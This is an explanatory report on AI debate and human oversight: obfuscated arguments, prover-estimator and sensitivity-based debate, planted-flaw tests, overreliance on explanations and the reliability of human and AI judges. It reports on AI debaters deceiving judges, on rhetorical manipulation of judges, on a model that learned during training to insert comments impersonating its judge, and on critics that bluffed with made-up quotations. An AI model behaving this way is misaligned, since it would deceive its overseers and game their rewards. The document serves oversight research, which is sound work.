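Writing out every step becomes impractical if the version that people can follow is much longer than the AI's own reasoning. A model may have learned shortcuts from its training data that let it reach an answer in a few steps, where a person would need millions. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the theory behind doubly-efficient debate, describes the natural remedy. Alice first gives her argument in large steps, then expands only the one that Bob doubts. If an argument has 1,000 large steps and each expands into 1,000 small ones, she writes 2,000 steps instead of a million, but this exposes an error only if Bob knows which large step is wrong.

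In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that he often can't know. They had tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. Most of the questions were about simple but counterintuitive physics, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Barnes and Christiano found several ways to cheat and changed the rules to prevent them. For example, a dishonest debater would say something ambiguous and later choose whichever meaning was more convenient. Their remedy for AI debaters was to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, so that the opponent can later ask the copy what it meant. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it can't adjust its answer to fit.

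They had no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, which are long arguments that both debaters know are flawed although neither can find the flaw. They illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. The honest debater cites the test and gives a proof that it is reliable. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X.

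The honest debater knows that at least one of those two statements is false, but can't say which without making progress on factoring the number. Splitting the range further doesn't help, since the honest debater has to guess again each time. After enough rounds, the judge checks a single candidate, which is almost certainly not a factor, and the dishonest debater wins.

The dishonest debater can also copy the honest one's complaint and say that some step in the proof of the primality test must be wrong, but that they don't know which. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument, a debater who says it is sound and an opponent who says it contains a flaw but can't locate it. Every step of the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step of the dishonest one. To tell them apart, the judge would have to check enough steps to find the flaw. A judge who could do that would not need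 a debate, because both sides could simply write out their full arguments.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that debate would fail on RSA-2048. The honest debater could explain that proving a primality test is much easier than factoring, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is stronger evidence than failing to find a factor. In the physics debates, the judge had no such clue. The researchers believed they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied.

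In their general method, a debater has to defend a given answer, whether or not it is true. The debater picks a relevant statement that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50 percent chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then argues that the statement is true and supports the answer. If the answer is wrong and the debater picks ten such statements independently, the chance that all ten are true is about one in 1,000. The debater can then base the conclusion on several false statements without knowing which ones are false, and so can't reveal them.

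Honest arguments in these debates were also long and brittle. Barnes and Christiano show two that had about 30 statements each, with less than half of the argument written out. At the end of a branch, the debaters disagreed at most about whether a statement was almost certain or 96 percent likely. But if 30 statements each had an independent 4 percent chance of being wrong, all of them would be true only 29 percent of the time. The judge therefore had to distinguish 96 percent from nearly 100 percent on questions of physics, and often needed to be at least 99 percent confident to side with the honest debater.

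They concluded that a judge may be able to trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw if the argument were wrong, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to overturn it. The same condition applies to random sampling. They also explain why an honest expert may have no such argument. Experience with similar cases may justify the expert's 90 percent confidence in an answer without providing an argument of reasonable length that a layperson could check step by step.

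One idea for exposing obfuscation is to test whether Alice knows what she claims to know. Bob could multiply two primes he has chosen and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether a certain range contains a factor of the product. Because he knows the answer, he can show that she can't reliably answer such questions. But Alice might recognise the test and admit that she doesn't know. For some problems, Bob can't make such a test. For example, creating a proof-of-work puzzle with a known solution can be as hard as solving one. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* leaves open which problems allow this kind of test.

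### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

*Prover–estimator debate*, which dates from 2025, no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the current version:

1. Alice, the prover, says whether the main claim is true. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that it is.
2. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each of them, and each combination of them, is to be true.
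3. Alice picks a subclaim for which she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. That subclaim becomes the new main claim, and they repeat the process until they reach a question that a person can answer.

In each round, the protocol compares Bob's earlier probability for a claim with the one his new estimates imply. Suppose he gave a claim a 30 percent probability, but his estimates for its subclaims imply 80 percent. Alice gains in proportion to the 50-point gap if she said 30 percent was too low, and loses the same amount if she said it was too high. In the last round, the human answer replaces Bob's new estimates. Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and later rounds count more than earlier ones.

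Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with 100 subclaims. Her conclusion needs all of them to be true, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. In the older kind of debate, Bob would have a 1 percent chance of picking the false one. Now he can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 99 percent chance of being true. These estimates imply that the main claim is false, so they agree with what he said before. If a person can judge the subclaims directly and Alice says that one of Bob's estimates is too low, she gains 0.01 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. Her average gain is

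$$0.99 \times 0.01 - 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.$$

She can't exploit a flaw she can't find herself. A code reviewer is often in Bob's position. When a change puts all its logic into one enormous function, the reviewer may be confident that it contains bugs but unable to point to one. Under these rules, the programmer has to supply enough tests to make the code believable even if the reviewer doubts some of them.

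### Why true arguments can still lose

Suppose that Alice is honest and all 100 of her subclaims are true. Bob can give the same estimates and say that one unknown subclaim is false and the conclusion fails. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only one percentage point off on each subclaim, so Alice has little to gain by challenging any of them. The protocol can't distinguish this case from the obfuscated one and is designed to reject both.

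An honest Alice is sure to be able to win only if her argument is *stable*. Suppose each subclaim's probability differs from the truth by at most $\varepsilon$. The argument is $\rho$-stable if the probability of the conclusion then differs from the truth by at most

$$\rho\,\varepsilon.$$

In the argument with 100 subclaims, errors of 1 percent could reverse the conclusion completely, so $\rho$ is 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this with the claim that most studies support a drug, in a case where two thirds of them do. To make that conclusion certainly false, Bob would have to give each supporting study a 25 percent chance of being wrong, so $\rho$ is 4. Alice can expose errors that large. The protocol multiplies the stakes by $\rho$ each round, so Alice gains more when Bob's lie is exposed than she has lost up to then.

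Soundness doesn't require stability. Whatever argument a dishonest Alice makes, there is a strategy for Bob that prevents her from gaining by it on average, even if neither of them can solve the subclaims. But completeness does require it. If a true claim has only unstable arguments, the protocol will reject it, which is safe but makes the AI less useful. (The 2025 version defined stability differently, and its main theorem contained an error. Three of the current authors found and fixed it.)

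The soundness guarantee also has practical limits. Bob has to assign a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims, and the bound on his computation grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in a round. That factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and far too large to be practical for 100. The theorem shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The proof's procedure for constructing him requires the right answers, so nobody can run it, and a developer would have to hope that training finds a similar strategy. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so Alice could still get away with lying on some of them.

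Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows. A commenter on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the post that introduced the protocol, asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the two should be similar models, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or the information she works from. If Alice is much stronger or very different, she may find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

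### Barnes's objection

In the same discussion, Barnes praised the formal work but argued that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always seen them as a problem of completeness. An overseer can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but will then also reject honest arguments that look the same. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples in the 2020 post.

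Irving replied that he agreed with her first comment. He hoped to run more debates with human participants and build datasets that test for obfuscated arguments, because he considered most experiments since 2018 too weak to detect the problem. Barnes said that stability, as the researchers then defined it, excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. Irving said that an honest argument must be stable and compact, and that Alice must know the correct answers to her own subclaims.

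So they largely agree about what the protocol does. It gives some protection to an overseer who mainly fears being deceived, because a dishonest AI can no longer win by making an argument too tangled for anyone to follow. But an overseer who has to check a long, honest and brittle argument is no better off than in 2020.

### Rejecting claims that are too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a person can judge it directly.

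Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 papers support a statistical assumption, and says that 66 of them do. If her conclusion is false, no more than 49 papers support the assumption, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has a 26 percent chance of catching an error. Ten independent picks would catch one about 95 percent of the time.

If Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the assumption, a single error makes her conclusion false. Checking one paper at random might have only a 2 percent chance of finding the error, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. Under the new protocol, Alice loses even if all 50 do support the assumption.

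The sensitivity $\rho$ is the same quantity as in the stability condition. To calculate it, Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that any set of errors large enough to reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He makes the sum of the weights as small as possible, and that sum is $\rho$. With 66 supporting papers, reversing the conclusion takes 17 errors, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and $\rho$ is 66/17, or just under 4. Bob then picks subclaims in proportion to their weights. If Alice's errors reverse the conclusion, each pick has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of finding one.

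| Papers said to support the claim, out of 99 | Fewest errors if a majority don't | Chance that one pick finds an error | Sensitivity $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

The weights can differ. Suppose the conclusion needs both one decisive experiment and a majority of the papers. The experiment gets a weight of 1, which raises $\rho$ only from 3.9 to 4.9, and Bob checks it about a fifth of the time. The protocol of Chen and colleagues would treat this conclusion as brittle, because it counts all answers equally and one wrong answer could overturn the result.

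The savings grow when each subclaim has subclaims of its own. Whether a paper supports the assumption may depend on many details of its data and methods. If Alice splits each claim into 99 parts at three levels, there are $99^3$, or 970,299, questions at the bottom. With a sensitivity of 4 at each level, one run of the debate catches a false claim with a probability of at least

$$\frac{1}{4^3} = \frac{1}{64}.$$

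The amount of checking therefore scales with 64 paths instead of 970,299. About 190 runs, each with one human judgement, would catch a false claim 95 percent of the time.

Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgement here, but the AIs would have to write out and check all 970,299 answers. A machine may be able to do that at three levels. At six levels, the AIs would have nearly a trillion answers to write out and check, while the new protocol would scale with 4,096 paths.

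The guarantee is also stronger than that of prover–estimator debate, since it holds for every question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Bob only has to understand how Alice's conclusion depends on her answers, whereas in the 2018 protocol he had to work out which answer was wrong. For a rule as simple as a majority vote, a short program could play his part, which makes this kind of debate close to spot-checking a single AI.

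### What a black box makes unavoidable

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Their proof gives the checking side every advantage: an honest Bob, the full tree of subclaims and unlimited conversation with Alice. Suppose Bob and the judge together consult $m$ human judgements, and the argument has $d$ levels with a sensitivity of at least $\rho$ at each. There is then always some way to change the human answers that makes the conclusion false but changes the checkers' probability of accepting it by at most

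$$\frac{m}{\rho^d}.$$

This is because checkers who look at few answers must miss most of some set of answers that would reverse the conclusion if changed. To be right at least 90 percent of the time whether the claim is true or false, the checkers need at least $0.8\,\rho^d$ judgements. With a sensitivity of $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$ levels, that is 52. The theorem assumes that the questions at the bottom are all different, since otherwise one answer could settle many of them.

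The count $m$ includes judgements that Bob predicts as well as those he gets from a person, so the bound doesn't contradict the earlier protocols, in which the person checks only one step. For the contract, $\rho$ is 10,000, and somebody honest has to consider nearly all the clauses. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob does this by predicting the lawyer's opinion of each clause, and the lawyer reads only the one Bob names. Halving a computation of $2^{40}$ steps has a sensitivity of only 2 in each round, but multiplying over 40 rounds gives $2^{40}$, or about a trillion, which is the length of the whole computation. Bob could pick the right half each time only because he had done the computation himself.

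A second AI can therefore do most of the work of checking a brittle argument. This becomes a problem when the work is too much for Bob as well, or when he can't predict human judgement well enough to do it.

A protocol could overcome the limit by using some knowledge of how human judgement works, as sum-check uses the formula behind a claim. Li and colleagues think this is implausible for human judgement, since it would amount to reading its code. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about people would be enough, or whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

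### Which arguments are robust enough

Conclusions that rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence are the best candidates for debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect low sensitivity in empirical science and legal arguments, where people weigh a lot of uncertain evidence. They expect high sensitivity in mathematical proofs, and suggest that the debaters prove the mathematical subclaims in Lean and debate only the rest.

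Legal arguments may be less robust than this suggests, because a case often fails if any one required element is missing. But a short list of requirements does little harm. A conclusion that requires four things to be true has a sensitivity of 4, about the same as a two-thirds majority. If each of the four depends on a two-thirds majority of its own evidence, the combined sensitivity is about 16. Arguments take too much work to check when the list is long, as with 10,000 clauses or a program in which every line must be free of security holes.

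Much of the oversight of AI agents involves claims of this second kind. For example, "The model broke no rule anywhere in this transcript" is false if a single step broke one. Debate can still help when a second model can find and point to the violation, such as a deleted file. It helps much less when the violation is a plan spread over many harmless-looking steps, because Bob may suspect the plan without being able to show it to the judge.

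A conclusion can have both robust and brittle arguments for it, and an honest debater needs only one robust argument. Barnes thinks it plausible that the honest debaters in her experiments used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. The 2025 post reported a proof that enough independent evidence makes an argument stable, but the proof used the definition that its authors later corrected. Somebody still has to establish that the evidence is independent. Ten studies that use the same faulty dataset are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, and a judge who reads only a summary of each may not notice that they share it.

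Some knowledge may have no robust argument that a person could follow. Barnes mentions Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate a language without seeing any translations. The model may correctly infer what a sentence means from patterns across millions of others, but have no short way to show this to someone who doesn't speak the language. She suspects such cases may be relatively rare. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggested that obfuscated arguments may also be hard to construct for most questions, because the lie has to be spread thinly over many statements that don't contradict each other.

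Nobody has settled how common either kind of case is, and theory alone can't settle it. In the 2025 discussion, Jacob Pfau proposed a test in which two debaters, but not the judge, can see a textbook's proof of a theorem, and they argue about whether it uses a certain other theorem. The honest debater can't win just by giving a correct proof, since the textbook may have used a different one, and has to find evidence about which approach is more natural. Results from many such questions would show how often debaters find a stable argument for something they know. Barnes wants experiments with well-trained judges who engage deeply with the material, and would test whether they reach the right answer very reliably, not just slightly more often than without a debate.

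Even a robust argument ends with a question to a person, and the theorems assume that the person's answer is correct, or correct on average. Another commenter on the 2025 post pointed out that Alice writes the subclaims and chooses which to pursue. If people tend to believe statements that sound positive, she can steer the debate to such a statement. Irving called this a big issue and said that a systematic human bias could make the result unsafe even if the judge could follow every branch of the argument.

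## Measuring what human checkers catch in the time they have

Overseers can measure how often people answer such questions correctly by asking some whose answers the overseers already know. In a *planted-flaw test*, a tester takes traces, proofs or contracts that careful readers have judged sound, puts a known flaw into some of them, and mixes these with the untouched ones. Checkers then review the whole set as they would in their real work, with a fixed time for each item. The tester records the detection rate, the share of sound items the checkers wrongly flag, and the minutes spent on each item.

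The detection rate means little without the false alarm rate and the time allowed for each item. A checker who flags every item finds every flaw, and one who has a week for each contract should find more than one who has an hour.

### Correcting the bound from a clean sample

The rule of three assumed a checker who notices every flaw. Suppose instead that a share $p$ of the items is flawed and the checker notices a share $d$ of the flaws in the items they read. Each random item then reveals a flaw with probability $dp$, so

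$$(1-dp)^n = 0.05 \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; p \approx \frac{3}{d\,n}.$$

If checkers catch every flaw, finding none in 900 traces puts the flaw rate below about 0.33 percent. If they catch 60 percent of flaws, the bound is $3/(0.6 \times 900)$, or about 0.56 percent. In the example with 10,000 traces a day, that allows up to 56 bad traces a day instead of 33.

The detection rate is an estimate. If the checkers found 30 of 50 planted flaws, their true rate could plausibly be from 46 to 72 percent. At 46 percent, the bound rises to 0.72 percent. Planting 500 flaws would narrow the range to about 56 to 64 percent.

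An overseer can also use the formula to decide how carefully people should read. Reading 900 traces at 80 minutes each takes 1,200 hours. If readers stop to verify things and take 280 minutes per trace, they get through only 257 in the same time. Even if this raises the detection rate from 60 to 95 percent, the bound worsens to about 1.2 percent, because the readers cover less than a third as many traces.

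Quick reading is better only if it catches every important kind of flaw reasonably often. If quick readers notice just 5 percent of faulty calculations, finding none in 900 traces puts an upper bound of 6.7 percent on the rate of such flaws, which is much looser than the slow readers' bound of 1.2 percent. Testers should therefore report a separate detection rate for each kind of flaw.

False alarms take time too. If checkers wrongly flag 2 percent of sound traces, a second reader has to recheck about 18 of the 900. If that reader also dismisses one in ten of the real flaws the checkers caught, the combined detection rate drops from 60 to 54 percent.

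### Why planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones

A tester can plant only the flaws they think of, and the checkers have probably thought of the same ones. A planted flaw may also contradict the text around it. If someone changes a 50 to a 51 halfway through a calculation, later lines may still use the 50. When a model makes the mistake itself, it usually carries the wrong number forward, so the later lines look consistent.

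Checkers also expect flaws in a test where one item in five has one. In the earlier example, five people read 30 traces a day, or six each. If one trace in 1,000 is bad, each reader will see one about every 167 working days, and may well have stopped looking hard by then. A deceptive model makes this worse, because its flaws will tend to be the kind that people miss.

Testers can reduce these differences by using real flaws that were discovered later, such as the sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts, and by mixing test items into the ordinary workload without telling the checkers. They can also reward a second model for planting flaws that checkers miss. A test without these precautions probably overstates how often checkers catch real flaws.

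### When people bother to check

A checker who could find a flaw may still not look for it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) measured *overreliance* as the share of an AI's wrong answers that people accept. People who accept a wrong answer have failed to catch an error, so these experiments are close to planted-flaw tests. In five studies, 731 online workers tried to identify which of four possible exits from a maze was the true one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests.

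In the first study, 340 people worked on easy, medium or hard mazes, with grids of 10, 25 or 50 squares a side. Half saw only the AI's suggestion, and half also saw its path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. The highlighting made no clear difference on the easy and medium mazes, but on the hard ones, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers. Following the AI's path is much quicker than searching for one on a hard maze, but it saves hardly any work on an easy maze because solving it takes so little effort.

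Another 170 people received the path as written directions, such as "left, up, right". They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighting, and about as many as people who got no explanation. In a later study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong answers. But a program had to find where the path crossed the wall before it could change the colour, and an overseer with such a program would hardly need people to check the answers.

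Incentives also mattered. When 114 people could earn 50 cents for a correct answer instead of one cent, they accepted fewer wrong answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it, so overreliance is not an inevitable bias. The worker in Huang and colleagues' model, who rationally skips the check, makes a similar calculation.

The mazes were a low-stakes game, and the explanations always showed exactly where the AI had gone. Few real explanations are so easy to use. Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI, in *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), that developers have few techniques for producing explanations that take much less work to verify than doing the task takes. A 20,000-word reasoning trace is more like the mazes' written directions than the highlighted path.

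### Do explanations help only when they allow verification?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Its evidence is a table of 29 results from earlier studies, showing whether a person and an AI together did better than either alone.

| Did the explanation allow verification? | Results | Team did better than either alone |
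|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | all 5 |
| No | 24 | 3, but the AI's answer and confidence score were enough without the explanation |

Most of the 24 explanations showed which parts of the input had influenced the AI. For a film review, an explanation might highlight the words that led the AI to call the review positive. A reader can see that those words are positive and still not know whether the reviewer liked the film. For a factual question, however, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source can show whether the AI's answer is correct.

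The pattern is very clean, perhaps partly because Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves and already knew the results. Whether an explanation allows verification can be a matter of judgement. For instance, they say the explanations allowed it in one study of questions about long texts, where people could discuss the answer with the AI, but not in another, where people read a fixed rationale.

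They also show how much cheap verification is worth. Suppose a person names the object in a picture correctly 80 percent of the time, and an AI only 10 percent. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, they accept those answers and work out the rest themselves, and their accuracy rises to

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.82.$$

An explanation may let people verify an answer in only one direction. For example, a valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but a path that goes through a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no way out.

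The argument is weaker for other uses of explanations. Fok and Weld limit it to individual decisions, where they think it largely doesn't matter whether an explanation describes how the AI really reached its answer. A justification the AI made up afterwards is good enough if it lets the person confirm the answer. But a developer looking for faults in a model needs a true account. If a model for diagnosing lung cancer bases its answer on a mark outside the lung, the diagnosis may be right, but the developer has learned that the model could fail on other scans. A regulator auditing a lender also needs a true account, as does an overseer who wants to know why an agent deleted a file.

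In these cases, the developer still has to verify a claim, but now the claim is that the model relied on the mark. One way to check is to remove the mark and see whether the diagnosis changes. An explanation that nobody can test in this way is as easy to accept wrongly as an unchecked answer.

More recent studies mostly use language models and written explanations, and their results are mixed. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several experiments in which explanations made people agree with an AI more often, whether or not it was right. It proposes measuring *error verifiability*, or whether a justification helps people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked an AI's answers against a document. Some also saw relevant passages from the document, and others saw an AI-written explanation. Both made people faster without making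 them less accurate, but people relied on the AI more when they saw explanations and less when they saw passages.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues that found no increase in overreliance from explanations. Participants could also see the evidence, and they often used it to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. The study did not repeat the maze experiments, but its findings fit their main result, since a relevant passage is usually quicker to check than an argument.

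### How accurately people judge debates

In a debate, each side is supposed to make checking easier by pointing out flaws in the other's argument. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) gave this approach strong support. People answered questions about a text they couldn't see, and their accuracy rose from 60 to 88 percent when they read a debate between two AIs that could see it. Some of that gain may come from the debaters quoting the text, which is different from helping a judge who already has all the evidence.

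*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro and colleagues, tested 507 people without hiding a text from them. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as mirror life. About half of them started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. In one condition, each participant read a single debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with turns of up to 100 words, and then chose again.

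Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent with debate. If debate had no effect, a change this large would happen by chance about 3 percent of the time. Accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent among people who instead questioned a single AI adviser assigned to defend one of the statements.

Debate therefore corrected more mistakes than it caused, but judges may still have ended up no more accurate than if they had guessed. Guessing would have been right half the time, and with roughly 100 people per condition, the margin of error on their final accuracy of 57.6 percent is about 10 points either way. The nine-point gap in final accuracy between debate and the single adviser could also be due to chance.

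Combining several judges helped somewhat. Groups that voted after the debate, with confident members' votes counting for more, were right 65.3 percent of the time. Letting people discuss the debate before voting did not improve accuracy. Confident judgements were more reliable, but even those with a stated confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right only 75 percent of the time, and they made up little more than a quarter of all judgements.

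The debaters in that study did not try to exploit the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what happens when one side does. They wrote 68 AI debates about four detective stories with known culprits. In 64 of them, one side used a rhetorical technique: an early claim meant to anchor the judge, a logical fallacy, jargon or extra length. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit. The techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95 percent interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

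Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the technique had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the average piece of rhetoric might have a smaller effect. But nobody tailored the techniques to the individual judge, as a capable model might. Participants who correctly identified the manipulated side were less likely to vote for it, but only 30 percent identified it correctly.

Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side naming the true culprit spoke first, and 41 percent when it spoke second. The same side spoke first in every version of a given story, so this compares two stories with two others, and the stories themselves may explain some of the difference. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77 percent of the time, against 46 percent for those who cited other things, such as motive. Telling judges to look for physical evidence might help,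 but the study didn't test this.

The study is also a useful model for controlling checking time. Participants had to spend a minimum time on each turn, and the researchers excluded anyone who read faster than 400 words a minute or failed a comprehension check. Without such controls, a low detection rate could mean people hadn't read the material.

### AI judges

A developer can avoid the limits of human time by using a weaker AI as the judge. Carro and colleagues found no consistent benefit from this. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Increasing a panel from three AI judges to seven made no reliable difference.

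Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles with known answers. A stronger model proposed a solution, a second copy of that model said whether the solution was right, and a weaker model judged. In the comparison version, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 in three of five pairs of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions, but showed no benefit in the other two pairs.

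In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge worked through the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge also checked less for itself. Like many people, gpt-oss-20B often relied on another opinion instead of checking. It did its own verification in 67 to 82 percent of the correct verdicts reviewed when there was no critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent when there was one.

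A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument changed almost nothing. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing in advance whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge will check what the critic says. Five pairs are too few to establish the rule. In earlier experiments, published in February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako found that debate did worse in 11 of 16 conditions than consultancy, in which AIs argue for their answers without an opponent. *When does debate help a weak judge?* extends the later work to mathematics, where debate failed only for the weakest pair.

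The judge's errors matter more when its verdicts train the model. A model in training can learn to exploit them and earn higher scores for worse work, which is called *reward hacking*. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. By the time training was 30 percent complete, about 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments, and its scores kept rising while its accuracy fell.

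Training a critic alongside the model kept the judge accurate for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic and 77.3 percent when it trained on the true answers. The two-point gain from the critic is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak, because a developer who doesn't know the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

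This worked only with a length limit on critiques, which was 150 words in their tests. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won nearly every time, because the judge favored longer ones. The researchers think a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless something prevents it. They also note that a short limit can keep a critic from explaining a subtle error. When they made the judge weaker still, the critic bluffed and made up quotations, and the judge often believed it.

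### How reliable a judge has to be

Many protocols need a judge who is right nearly every time. In the example with three levels of subclaims from Li and colleagues' sensitivity-based debate, it took about 190 runs, with one human judgement each, to catch a false claim 95 percent of the time. If the overseer rejects a claim after one lost run, a true claim passes only if all 190 judgements are right. The table compares this with an argument that needs ten correct judgements, assuming mistakes are independent.

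| Accuracy of each judgement | Chance that all 10 are right | Chance that all 190 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 57.6% (after a debate, Carro and colleagues) | 0.4% | almost zero |
| 75% (the most confident of those judges) | 6% | almost zero |
| 88% (debates about a hidden text) | 28% | almost zero |
| 99% | 90% | 15% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 83% |

The experimental figures may underestimate how well people would do in the theoretical protocols. Participants in the experiments judged a whole debate, whereas in the protocols a person judges only the small step at the end, such as whether twice 64 is 125. People should do much better on questions like that, but none of these experiments measured how much better, or whether debaters can reduce a real dispute to a question that easy.

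Asking more people helps if their mistakes are unrelated. If each judge is right 57.6 percent of the time, the majority vote of about 230 judges would be right 99 percent of the time. But if a question misleads people, so that each judge has only a 41 percent chance of answering correctly, the majority vote of 101 judges would be right about 3 percent of the time. A debater who can choose the question will look for one that misleads people in this way.

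This is a good reason to prefer, as Barnes does, experiments that demand high reliability. A statistically significant difference shows that debate probably helps on average, but judges could still be wrong 42 percent of the time. In her own physics debates, where the verdict could depend on a few percentage points of probability, judges who did slightly better than before would still have lost track of the truth. She also tried debates about a short story and concluded that debate would not work robustly there, mostly because people often don't know why they interpret a passage as they do.

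A judge's average accuracy is even less informative if a model has trained against that judge, because the model will have learned to produce the cases the judge gets wrong. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe average cases, since they assigned the statements their debaters defended. A test of reliability would let the dishonest debater choose the false claim it rates as easiest to defend, and would count every wrong verdict.

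By the rule of three, it takes about 300 verdicts without a mistake to show that judges are wrong less than 1 percent of the time. If they make one mistake, it takes about 475. Liu and colleagues planned for 15 minutes per verdict at $18 an hour, so 300 verdicts would cost $1,350. Barnes wants well-trained judges. If each verdict took them four hours at $100 an hour, the test would cost $120,000, and showing an error rate below 0.1 percent would cost ten times as much.

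## Wording a claim that a model can be overseen

A developer that has measured what its reviewers catch can still lose much of that information when it words its claim. For example, "People can review the model's reasoning" is true whether a company reads every trace or stores the traces and reads none.

A useful claim includes the behaviour the checkers looked for, the cases it covers, who or what did the checking, how much time and money the checking took, the share of real flaws these checkers catch in the time they have (the detection rate), and how many flaws could remain. If the cases checked were a random sample, a reader can calculate the last figure from the number of cases and the detection rate, and notice if the developer got it wrong.

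Each answer limits what the claim means. If reviewers looked only for forbidden file access, a clean result is no evidence about calculation mistakes. If they read last month's traces, the result is only indirect evidence about the model that replaces this one.

### The example with 10,000 traces

In the earlier example, a model writes 10,000 traces a day, and five people with 40 hours between them read 30 of them. Suppose they look for unauthorised actions for 30 days and find none.

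| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Planning or attempting an action the model had no permission to take |
| Cases | The 300,000 traces from those 30 days |
| Checkers | Five people, who read 900 traces picked at random |
| Cost | 80 minutes per trace, or 1,200 hours in total ($60,000 at $50 an hour) |
| Detection rate | 60 percent, from a test with planted flaws |
| Error left possible | Up to about 56 flawed traces a day, with 95 percent confidence |

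The developer could then write: "In 30 days, our reviewers read 900 of 300,000 traces, chosen at random, and found no unauthorised actions. In tests, our reviewers catch about 60 percent of such actions, so we are 95 percent confident that fewer than about 56 traces a day contained an unauthorised action."

The 60 percent detection rate is an estimate. If it came from only 50 planted flaws, a cautious developer would either plant more flaws or publish a limit of 72 traces a day, which assumes the lowest plausible detection rate.

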